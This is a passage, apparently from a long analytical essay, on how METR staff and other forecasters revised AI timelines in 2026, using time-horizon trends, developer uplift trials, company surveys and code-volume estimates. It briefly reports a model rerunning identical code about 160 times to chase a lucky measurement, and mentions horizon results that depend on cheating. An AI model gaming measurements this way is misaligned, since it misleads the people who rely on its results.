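Her January range was probably too narrow even without that argument. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to her median and 80th percentile, gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. A Bayesian who gives something a 1% chance has at most a 2% chance of ever raising it to 50%, and Cotra did so within two months. A curve with a fatter tail would make the change less surprising. She was also forecasting slightly different things, because in January she predicted the longest horizon METR would report, and in March she predicted what METR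 would find if it had suitable tasks.

That difference now makes both forecasts hard to score. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol range from about 11 hours, which is below Cotra's January median, to more than 270, which is above her March guess. In July, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours. Both forecasts concern tasks like those in METR's suite, so Naam's evidence that AI handles much shorter tasks in OpenAI's daily research does not count against either.

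Her revenue prediction for 2026 is easier to check. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. By July, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track to exceed $200 billion. She appears to have underestimated revenue for the second year in a row, although this time the result should fall within her range.

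She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not. She had about 80% confidence in each prediction, so she expected about one miss per list. The first list included organizing a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The second included organizing a 100-guest wedding and writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The prediction about the paper failed within months, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

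### The chance of full automation in 2026

In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She defined this as the point when the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She thought that if the company had done so in January, progress would have practically stopped.

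She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field, a milestone close to TED-AI. Her main route to it in 2026 was full automation of AI research around the middle of the year, followed by rapid acceleration. If nearly all of the 5% came from that route, she was giving TED-AI roughly even odds of following full automation by the end of the year. Readers who disagree with her 10% for full automation may disagree even more about how fast progress would be afterwards.

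After the post appeared, several other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her that 10% seemed a bit high. In March, she wrote that the figure felt about right again. Keeping it at 10% was in effect a slight increase, because by the formula for the passage of time, seven weeks without automation would alone have lowered it to just under 9%.

Cotra kept her probability of full automation near 10% even though her forecast for the horizon had risen at least fourfold. She explained that AI research requires not only software engineering but also research judgement and creativity, in which AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers. On this view, a longer software horizon is only weak evidence that full automation is close.

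In November 2025, when the longest horizon was about two hours, Cotra's colleague Nikola Jurkovic used the trend to argue that full automation was not imminent. By March, Cotra considered that kind of argument much shakier, and for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule out full automation soon. She still thought it much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. Neither of her posts gives a median date for AGI, so they do not show how far her overall timeline moved.

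### Colleagues who read the same results differently

Joel Becker, who works on capability measurement at METR, had trusted the seven-month doubling time more than the four-month one. He told the Latent Space podcast in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had, in a sense, proved his trend line wrong. He was not sure how much of the gap came from the model's ability and how much from the difficulty of the tasks METR happened to have at that length. He also thought people pay too much attention to single models, and that one to three years of results are more informative.

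Even so, Becker placed himself among the METR staff with longer timelines and Jurkovic among those with shorter ones. His main reason was that automating 90% of AI research would not be enough for AI to improve itself without people. Someone would still have to replace broken chips in a data centre or call the water company when the cooling fails, and he knew of no benchmark that tracks such work. He said that even if AI reached a time horizon of a year, he would be unsure whether AI research was fully automated.

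He also expects growth in computing power to slow. Researchers need computing power to discover and test better algorithms, so this could slow algorithmic progress too. In the simplest version of the argument, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. Becker added many caveats, including that AI systems may do enough research themselves to offset the effect.

Becker could give up the seven-month trend and keep his longer timelines without contradicting himself, because he thinks the horizon is weak evidence about full automation. But by conservation of expected evidence, if faster growth would not shorten his timeline, slower growth should not lengthen it. He gave no date before or after, so nobody can check whether he follows that rule.

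The hosts mentioned that Becker had been the most profitable trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. He said that most of his profit came from one market on charitable donations, whose outcome he could influence by donating, and that they should respect his forecasting less because of it.

In September 2025, Filan interviewed David Rein, a co-author of METR's time horizon study, for *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Rein said he had been very sceptical of plotting AI ability against calendar time, because progress seemed to depend on arbitrary company decisions and on who got the latest chips. The regularity of the trend surprised him and gave him more respect for simple economic models of AI progress.

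The other study was METR's trial of software developers, who believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The trial made Rein less sure what a one-week horizon (40 hours of work) would mean for AI research. He had been more confident that, at that point, researchers could hand over weeks of work and progress would accelerate. Afterward, he gave more weight to other obstacles, such as the difficulty of telling an AI system exactly what to do, and to the possibility that automatic scoring exaggerates what AI can do.

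Rein became more confident about when AI would reach a given horizon because of the trend, but the trial left him less sure what would happen next. A forecaster in that position might reasonably widen her distribution of AGI arrival dates without moving its median, and a poll that collected only medians would not show the change.

Rein also told Filan, with very low confidence, that the horizon was probably doubling every four months. That rate would give four hours by the end of 2025, eight hours in spring 2026 and 16 hours in the autumn. The estimates were higher, at nearly five hours in November and 12 hours in February. Lee reports that Rein stressed how noisy the February figure was. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating*, an interview published in May 2026, Rein said he was still somewhat surprised by how well the original trend had held.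 He took that as fairly good evidence that the trend would continue.

In the same interview, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave AI only a few percent chance of beginning to improve itself autonomously in 2026, though she said her figure would vary from day to day. She could imagine how it might happen. Fast progress on easily checked tasks might reflect a general ability that developers had not yet drawn out on other work. AI agents could then take on many known but laborious improvements, such as building better training exercises and making programs run faster on the same chips. Because they had read so much research, they might also learn to predict which experiments would fail, which would save the time and computing power needed to run them.

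Barnes thinks such small probabilities deserve attention, just as a patient would want to know about a 1% chance of a terminal illness. But she thinks some of the AI Futures Project's models depend too much on METR's time horizon. She finds it plausible either that the trend will carry over to other kinds of work or that it won't.

Her few percent and Cotra's 10% are estimates for similar events by the same deadline, made within about four months of each other. The difference in how they word their milestones probably doesn't explain the whole gap. METR's *Notes* also includes a simple timeline model by Thomas Kwa, another member of its staff, which predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. METR's staff see the same measurements but disagree, largely about how much they can infer from a software horizon about the rest of AI research.

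### What METR's staff predicted in polls

Jurkovic first polled METR's staff about AGI while he was an intern there, using the automation of 95% of 2023's remote jobs as the milestone. He reported that more than half of the employees had a median forecast before the end of 2030. When a reader asked about the whole staff, he guessed that about 80% had medians before 2030, but warned that his method was not very robust. He did not say how many people had answered.

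The result is less precise than it sounds because someone with a median of 2027 and someone with a median of late 2030 both count toward "more than half", although their plans might differ greatly. Another reader objected to the milestone itself because people disagree about how hard remote jobs are. Some think AI could already do many of them, so two people with the same view of AI progress could give different dates. That reader would have preferred to ask when AI will greatly accelerate AI research.

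Late in 2025, Jurkovic asked METR staff what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The longest published horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. Jurkovic thought the group was close to representative of METR, perhaps with slightly shorter timelines.

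A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that fits both averages has a median of about 22 hours, close to Cotra's forecast a few weeks later. The horizon would have to double about every four and a half months to reach that median from 2 hours 42 minutes, so the respondents expected growth much closer to the recent pace than to the seven-month trend. One reader was surprised by how far their forecasts exceeded that trend. The 29% is a rough figure because, with only ten respondents, changing one answer from 10% to 90% would raise the average by eight percentage points.

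The forecasts assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable number at the end of 2026. Respondents put the chance that the question would have a clear answer at only about 60%, mainly because METR had so few tasks longer than eight hours. Their concern was justified, since one of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours, would miss both thresholds, while the other two, 71 and 270 hours, would pass both. METR's update in November used some much longer tasks, so people could also disagree about whether its results are comparable with those of 2025.

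The horizon reached 12 hours only a few months after the poll, which suggests that respondents underestimated the probability of fast growth. But someone who excludes results that depend on cheating could still dispute that the horizon has passed 32 hours.

### Two simulated days with 200-hour AIs

In early 2026, METR ran a two-hour exercise to find out what its work would be like with much better AI (Kwa, 2026). A manager and two researchers acted out their normal jobs as if they had AI systems with a 200-hour time horizon, which METR expected in 12 to 18 months. In the exercise, only METR had these systems, and everyone else still had the technology of February 2026.

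Kwa set the rules and judged the results. The imaginary systems succeeded half the time on 200-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 40-hour tasks, if the tasks were about as tidy as those in METR's suite. Kwa decided how well the systems did on work that was harder to check. The players recorded their own and their AI agents' work hour by hour in a shared spreadsheet. They completed two simulated working days, and their agents also worked overnight.

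Most people estimated that they would get three to five times as much done as with the AI of February 2026, or one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa cautioned that they may have been too optimistic and that the figure would differ between teams. The imaginary systems had about 17 times the horizon of the real ones. If they made researchers three times as fast, then speed grows roughly as

speed ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

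because 17^0.39 is about 3. Each doubling of the horizon would then make researchers about 31% faster. If they were five times as fast, the exponent would be about 0.57 and each doubling would make them 48% faster.

The difference matters for longer forecasts. Making researchers ten times as fast as in February 2026 requires a horizon of about 4,400 hours (more than two years of full-time work) under the lower exponent, but about 700 hours (roughly four months) under the higher one. A timeline model that requires a tenfold speed-up would therefore give very different dates with each estimate.

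The players ran into limits that had little to do with how well AI writes code. Their agents carried out ideas almost immediately, so the players spent most of their time checking and understanding the results. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on tasks that suited them, such as improving a clearly defined score. Researchers would have to plan their projects so that those tasks were ready to run at the end of the day.

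Kwa sketched a future research project that would take 42 days but need only about eight hours of work from AI agents, apart from running the tests. The rest of the time would go to running experiments, waiting for access to an unreleased model and getting feedback. The AI company's review would take 14 days.

Cunningham, one of the players, also had to wait for new test runs and for comments from colleagues. He suggested that agents could predict those comments, along with survey and benchmark results, so that researchers could improve their work before asking anyone. The predictions could make each round of real feedback more useful, but would not replace it. The exercise supports Becker's view that work outside coding can hold back automation, and suggests how AI might ease some of those limits.

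The exercise is weak evidence about timelines because Kwa decided how well the AI systems did on the messier work, and the players imagined how much time they would save. METR's developer trial had already shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed-up, even with real AI. The exercise is more useful for making the staff's assumptions explicit. Kwa suggested running a version about AI research, which could provide inputs for timeline models.

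Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, so an expected arrival in 12 to 18 months implies a doubling time of three to four and a half months. The poll implied about four and a half months. METR's staff may have raised their expectations since the poll mainly because the horizon had already reached 12 hours, and less because they expected it to grow faster. Part of that higher starting point came from METR's switch to a larger task suite.

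### A finding that METR did not expect

METR's own work most clearly changed minds in November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and concluded that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

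There is less public evidence that AI caused the acceleration than that the acceleration happened. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version, including most of the evidence METR had found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

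Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's comments on the report, which some of her colleagues had worked on. She said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The company crosses that threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

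Doubling the pace of research is still far from full automation, which Cotra had given a 10% chance of arriving in 2026. Human researchers remained in control at Anthropic and used AI mainly as an assistant, so full automation will probably not arrive that year. That would fit her forecast, but one outcome is almost no evidence of whether 10% was a good estimate.

Zvi, a commentator on AI, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and he was surprised that they and many others were surprised. His *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many people reconsidering their timelines after the report and argues that they should have done so months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that AI was speeding up their research, and Zvi asks what people had expected METR to find.

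His criticism is justified for anyone who had good reason to believe the companies and ignored them. But AI companies benefit from appearing to make rapid progress, so a careful forecaster might have given their statements only partial weight. Confirmation from an outside group with access to internal data would then justify a further update. The more likely the forecaster had thought METR was to find a much smaller speed-up, the larger that update should be.

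### Do people with short timelines choose this work?

METR's staff may have short timelines because of what they measure, or they may have joined because they already had short timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 has less reason to spend a career testing today's models for catastrophic risks. Cotra had studied timelines for years before she joined, and Jurkovic helped with *AI 2027*.

This kind of selection could produce the 80% share that Jurkovic guessed, even if no measurement ever changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 40% of the people qualified to work at METR had medians before 2030, and that they were six times as likely as the others to end up there. They would then make up 80% of the staff.

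Selection explains the errors in METR's forecasts less convincingly. If the staff were biased toward fast progress, their short-range predictions should usually be too high. Cotra's benchmark predictions for 2025 were too high, but she soon judged her 2026 horizon forecast much too low. The horizon also grew faster than the four-month trend that Rein had cautiously favoured, and METR's team underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. These cases are few, and several depend on noisy measurements, but they do not show a steady bias toward fast progress.

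Selection also does not easily explain why people changed their forecasts after joining. Becker gave up the seven-month trend even though he had longer timelines than many of his colleagues. People outside METR moved in the same direction at about the same time. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast, was finishing a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer when improvements in AI agents shifted opinion back toward shorter ones.

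A more direct test would be to survey METR applicants about their timelines when they apply and every year afterward, whether or not they joined. If those who joined already had much shorter timelines than those who did not, selection would explain part of the difference. If the two groups started out alike and diverged only when METR's staff saw new results first, the measurements would be the more likely cause. Jurkovic's poll about AGI surveyed the staff only once, after both selection and the measurements could have affected their timelines.

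## Whether working with AI is a reliable guide to its progress

METR's staff measure AI systems and also work with them all day, so some of the changes in their forecasts may come from personal experience instead of test results. This may also be true of engineers at AI companies, and outsiders learn of their impressions through surveys and interviews. People who work with AI see how it handles messy work that no benchmark contains, but they rarely see how long the same work would have taken them without it.

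Researchers summarize the benefit of AI assistance as uplift, the factor by which it speeds up a person's work. If AI cuts the time for a task by 20%, uplift is 1/0.8, or 1.25x. A figure below 1x means AI slows the person down. A forecaster might use the current level of uplift to judge how close AI is to automating research, or the growth in uplift to judge how fast AI is approaching that point. People could be wrong about the level and still be roughly right about the growth.

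### The 2025 developer trial

The best evidence on self-perception comes from a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 software developers between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each and strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

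Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

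Fixing the tasks before the coin flip was important because AI can increase lines of code and completed contributions, the measures used in earlier field studies, without increasing the amount of useful work done. The table converts each result into uplift.

| Source | Change in task time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
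| Developers, forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers, estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Simply comparing average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and using it throughout the trial barely changed their minds. Their estimates of that effect were still closer than those of the outside experts, who had a financial incentive to be accurate, so familiarity with the work may have helped a little.

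Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the work feel faster than it is, but it was unclear whether they had traded speed for ease.

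The trial provides little evidence about later models. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable AI to speed up even these developers, and thought early-2025 tools might already help on small new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that newer models needed far less guidance and that citing the slowdown three months later would be a mistake.

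The finding about self-perception should last longer. It is a good reason to discount self-reports, though a poor reason to ignore them. The developers' estimate afterwards was about 1.5 times the measured uplift (1.25/0.84). When the true uplift is close to 1x, an error of that size can make a slowdown look like a speed-up. If people who report 4x make the same proportional error, their true uplift is about 2.7x, which is still large.

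### When developers would not give up AI

METR began a new version of the experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks both figures are probably too low, mainly because the study missed the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made developers more selective.

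The choice of which tasks to submit can lower the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI speeds up seven of them by 1.1x and the other three by 3x, so all ten take about 7.4 hours, an uplift of 1.36x. If the developer submits only the seven with the smaller speedup, the measured uplift is 1.1x. METR judged that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the developers missing from the experiment include the heaviest users of AI.

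The design also assumed that people do one task at a time. By late 2025, many developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some dropped tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. METR considers the results very weak evidence about how much the speedup from AI had grown, although its conversations with participants suggest that it had grown.

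The original trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. Becker told Latent Space that in early 2025 developers were giving METR basically all their tasks. But the participant who warned against citing the slowdown recalls holding back important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones on which AI might have helped more. This account suggests that the trial slightly understated uplift, though one person's memory does not overturn the result.

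### What people at AI companies report

Surveys of AI companies' own staff give much higher figures. At Anthropic, reported coding uplift rose from about 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The geometric mean was also about 4x. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's trial.

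The surveys between those two dates were small, and their results did not rise steadily. In one, sixteen people estimated their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. At least one person answered 8x, and without that answer the mean would have been about 2.2x. An earlier survey of Anthropic's power users, discussed in *wunan's Shortform*, had the same median but a mean above 3x. The mean therefore fell from one survey to the next even though the models were improving, so sampling noise and changes in who answered could account for part of the rise to 4x.

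It is also unclear what "4x" means. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition: AI helps as much as if every employee had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. A weaker claim is that the tasks people now do with AI would take them four times as long without it. Greenblatt thought the first claim very unlikely and guessed that the uplift from Mythos was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. If he came to believe in 4x in the first sense, his median for Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years, almost entirely because AI would already be further along than he had thought.

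The two interpretations differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, although the project hardly needed one. This saves a lot of time but adds little value. Anthropic staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the value. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR checked seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed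 took part, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. They may instead have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work. If the first explanation is right, evaluators can learn to discount their impressions, which makes their experience a better guide to AI progress than that of most users.

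METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a study of seven METR employees, supports this a little. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the finished work, and METR divided that by the time the employees had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average. Several employees gave METR their own estimates, which were all lower than the calculated ones.

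METR treats the calculated figures as soft upper bounds on uplift. In a sample from one employee, about 47% of the estimated time was for work the person would not have done without AI. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without AI. Someone who spends half the day coding with a 4x time saving and half in meetings has an overall uplift of at most 2.5x. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates of the effort behind contributions to OpenAI's Codex, because engineers without AI would not have tried to build the same things.

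### Eight times as much code

The amount of code merged into a company's shared codebase can be used to check these surveys without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers, though others at METR disagree.

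Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher produces:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by eight and leaves other work unchanged, research output rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

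Extra code might add little to research if researchers still need the same number of hours to choose experiments and interpret results. Kwa replies that they would then have little reason to write so much of it. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, researchers who allocated their time well would at most double their code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase suggests that they still get some value from the extra code.

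Kwa then tries different assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. If the two replace each other poorly, coding must have become about 23 times as fast to explain the eightfold increase. Researchers would now spend only 17% of their time on it, and the time they saved would give an uplift of 2.75x. If code is a very good replacement, they would spend 95% of their time coding, at only 4.2 times the old speed, and uplift would be 3.07x. The answer hardly changes because the two effects nearly cancel out. For small departures from the simple formula, the correction is proportional to

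−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2

where *M* is the increase in code. This expression is zero when *M* equals e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

Other errors could still affect the result despite the cancellation. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the simple formula would give exactly 2x, and if they had spent a quarter, it would give 1.7x.

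AI may also write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Combining that with a coding share of one third gives an uplift of 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess. Much of the gap between Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates could therefore come from how Anthropic's researchers used to spend their time and how wordy its code has become, both of which Anthropic could measure.

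Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was only 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. He saw no sign that the newer models were much wordier.

He also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. If the gain on important code is only the cube root of the gain on unimportant code (3x instead of 27x, for example), his estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. He finds it harder to account for code that is barely useful, or that people write because working with AI is fun. His central estimate is about 2.5x, assuming that AI gives no help outside coding, and any such help would raise it.

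### Whether a constant bias matters

Some forecasters use Anthropic's surveys without trusting the 4x figure. They argue that if employees have always exaggerated by about the same amount, the growth in their answers is still informative. They track the gain from using AI, which is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means no gain. In the surveys, the gain rose twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos was unusually strong for its date, and adjusting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months.

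The argument works only if the constant bias applies to the gain rather than to total uplift. If people always report twice their true gain, the true uplift went from 1.125x to 2.5x, and the gain still grew twelvefold. But if they always overstate their total uplift by the factor of 1.5 from METR's trial, the true uplift went from 0.84x to about 2.7x. The initial gain was then negative, so it has no doubling time, although uplift still clearly improved.

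The bias may also have grown. As AI gets faster, people can use it for more low-value tasks, which widens the gap between time saved and value added. Excitement about a new model could also increase the bias. Comparing the surveys with other estimates gives a sense of how much the bias matters, although the estimates do not all measure the same kind of uplift.

| Estimate | Start | End | Doubling time of the gain |
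|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff surveys | 1.25x | 4x, 7 months later | 2 months |
| Dario Amodei, overall speed-up | 1.05x | 1.15x to 1.2x, 6 months later | 3 to 4 months |
| Kwa's simple formula, from merged code | 1.6x | 2.8x, 6 months later | 3.6 months |
| Greenblatt's guesses | 1.3x | 1.55x, about 4.5 months later | 5 months |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.3x | 2x, 12 months later | 7 months |

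Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his figures in a February 2026 interview quoted in a comment on Greenblatt's post. METR's respondents estimated from memory that their uplift in March 2025 was 1.3x, during a period when the trial found a slowdown for a different group of developers. The estimates are not fully independent, because Greenblatt's guesses draw partly on conversations with Anthropic employees.

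Even so, the estimates of how long the gain took to double all fall between two and seven months. This makes the trend more credible than any single estimate of the gain's size, but the range is too wide to support a precise forecast. METR's respondents also did not expect such fast growth to continue. They expected their uplift to reach only 2.5x by March 2027, which would mean the gain took about 20 months to double.

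### From faster employees to faster progress

AI can speed up a company's progress less than it speeds up the work of its staff, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that a 4x uplift in staff productivity made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt found this hard to believe and thought about 5x would be enough. Kwa uses an older formula of Greenblatt's, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 3.5x would be enough.

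These conversions matter as much as the surveys. The same 4x uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast according to Greenblatt and 2.1 times as fast according to the formula Kwa uses. If progress follows a similar power law but needs a 40x uplift to double, as Anthropic's statement implies, a 4x uplift would make it only 1.3 times as fast.

METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If AI caused 80% of the speedup, as METR guessed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's formula would then imply an average uplift of about 2.7x, and Anthropic's conversion about 18x, far more than Anthropic's employees reported. This check is rough because a benchmark index is an imperfect measure of research progress, but it suggests that Anthropic's conversion was too pessimistic about the effect of faster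 researchers. The faster growth also fits a substantial uplift better than a negligible one.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

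Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded more impressed a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a lot and still only keep progress at its usual pace. His remark gives outsiders no figure to check, but they can at least use a capability index to compare the company's pace with its own past.

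Anthropic and DeepMind both say that AI writes most of their code, but only Anthropic's index has clearly accelerated. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. One reason is that people have to review the code, which Anthropic says became a bottleneck once AI was producing so much of it. AI code is often not good enough to use even when it passes automatic tests. In a METR study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI contributions that passed the tests in a standard software benchmark.

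### Which experiences deserve weight

A sudden feeling that AI has become useful is easy to misread. Wiblin describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them a powerful alien tool. Wiblin attributes the change to the chance of an error at each step having fallen far enough that delegating a task became faster than doing it.

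A small improvement can be enough to make AI agents worth using. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person has to do the task anyway. Delegating then takes 63 minutes on average if the agent succeeds 45% of the time, and 57 minutes if it succeeds 55% of the time. The user may go from never using agents to using them every day, although the agents have improved only slightly. Karpathy's reversal is therefore good evidence that agents had become practical for his work, but weak evidence that progress had accelerated.

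Impressive single results also need checking. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic made several claims that it had produced a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's idea. An evaluator who updates on the first report should expect to reverse part of that update later.

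Yes-or-no judgements have a similar problem. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said yes, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

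Experience is more useful for finding out what AI still gets wrong. Mythos Preview outperformed top humans on Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short of a researcher. Anthropic instead relied mainly on employees' daily use of the model. In one example from employees, the model finished an optimization task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. In another, it wrote a technical tutorial, and the user kept finding factual errors even after asking the model to check it. Such failures help explain why fast coding does not amount to automated research. Forecasters can track whether these failures become rarer.

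Such observations still need independent checks because Anthropic's staff have an interest in their models' success. The official who judged that Mythos was not close to replacing senior researchers also relied on impressions that the company admits are hard to explain to outsiders.

Better surveys would make personal estimates more useful. METR recommends asking about the value of work rather than its speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, because they may be less biased than the employees themselves. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in AI forecasting. They would give more precise answers, but might also have the strongest prior views about timelines. METR also wants to survey the same participants again, which would show whether the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 matches what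 they report then.

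## Three forecasters' dated records

METR's staff have published too few forecasts to show how one person's timeline changes over several years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published many more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has a shorter record but explains his revisions in more detail. All three follow METR's results closely but don't build its tests. Greenblatt also runs his own experiments on what AI agents can do.

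### Two medians since 2018

In January 2026, Lifland compiled his and Kokotajlo's past median dates for AGI from old posts, surveys and forecasting sites. The table adds two large revisions made since then. A year on its own means roughly the middle of that year.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
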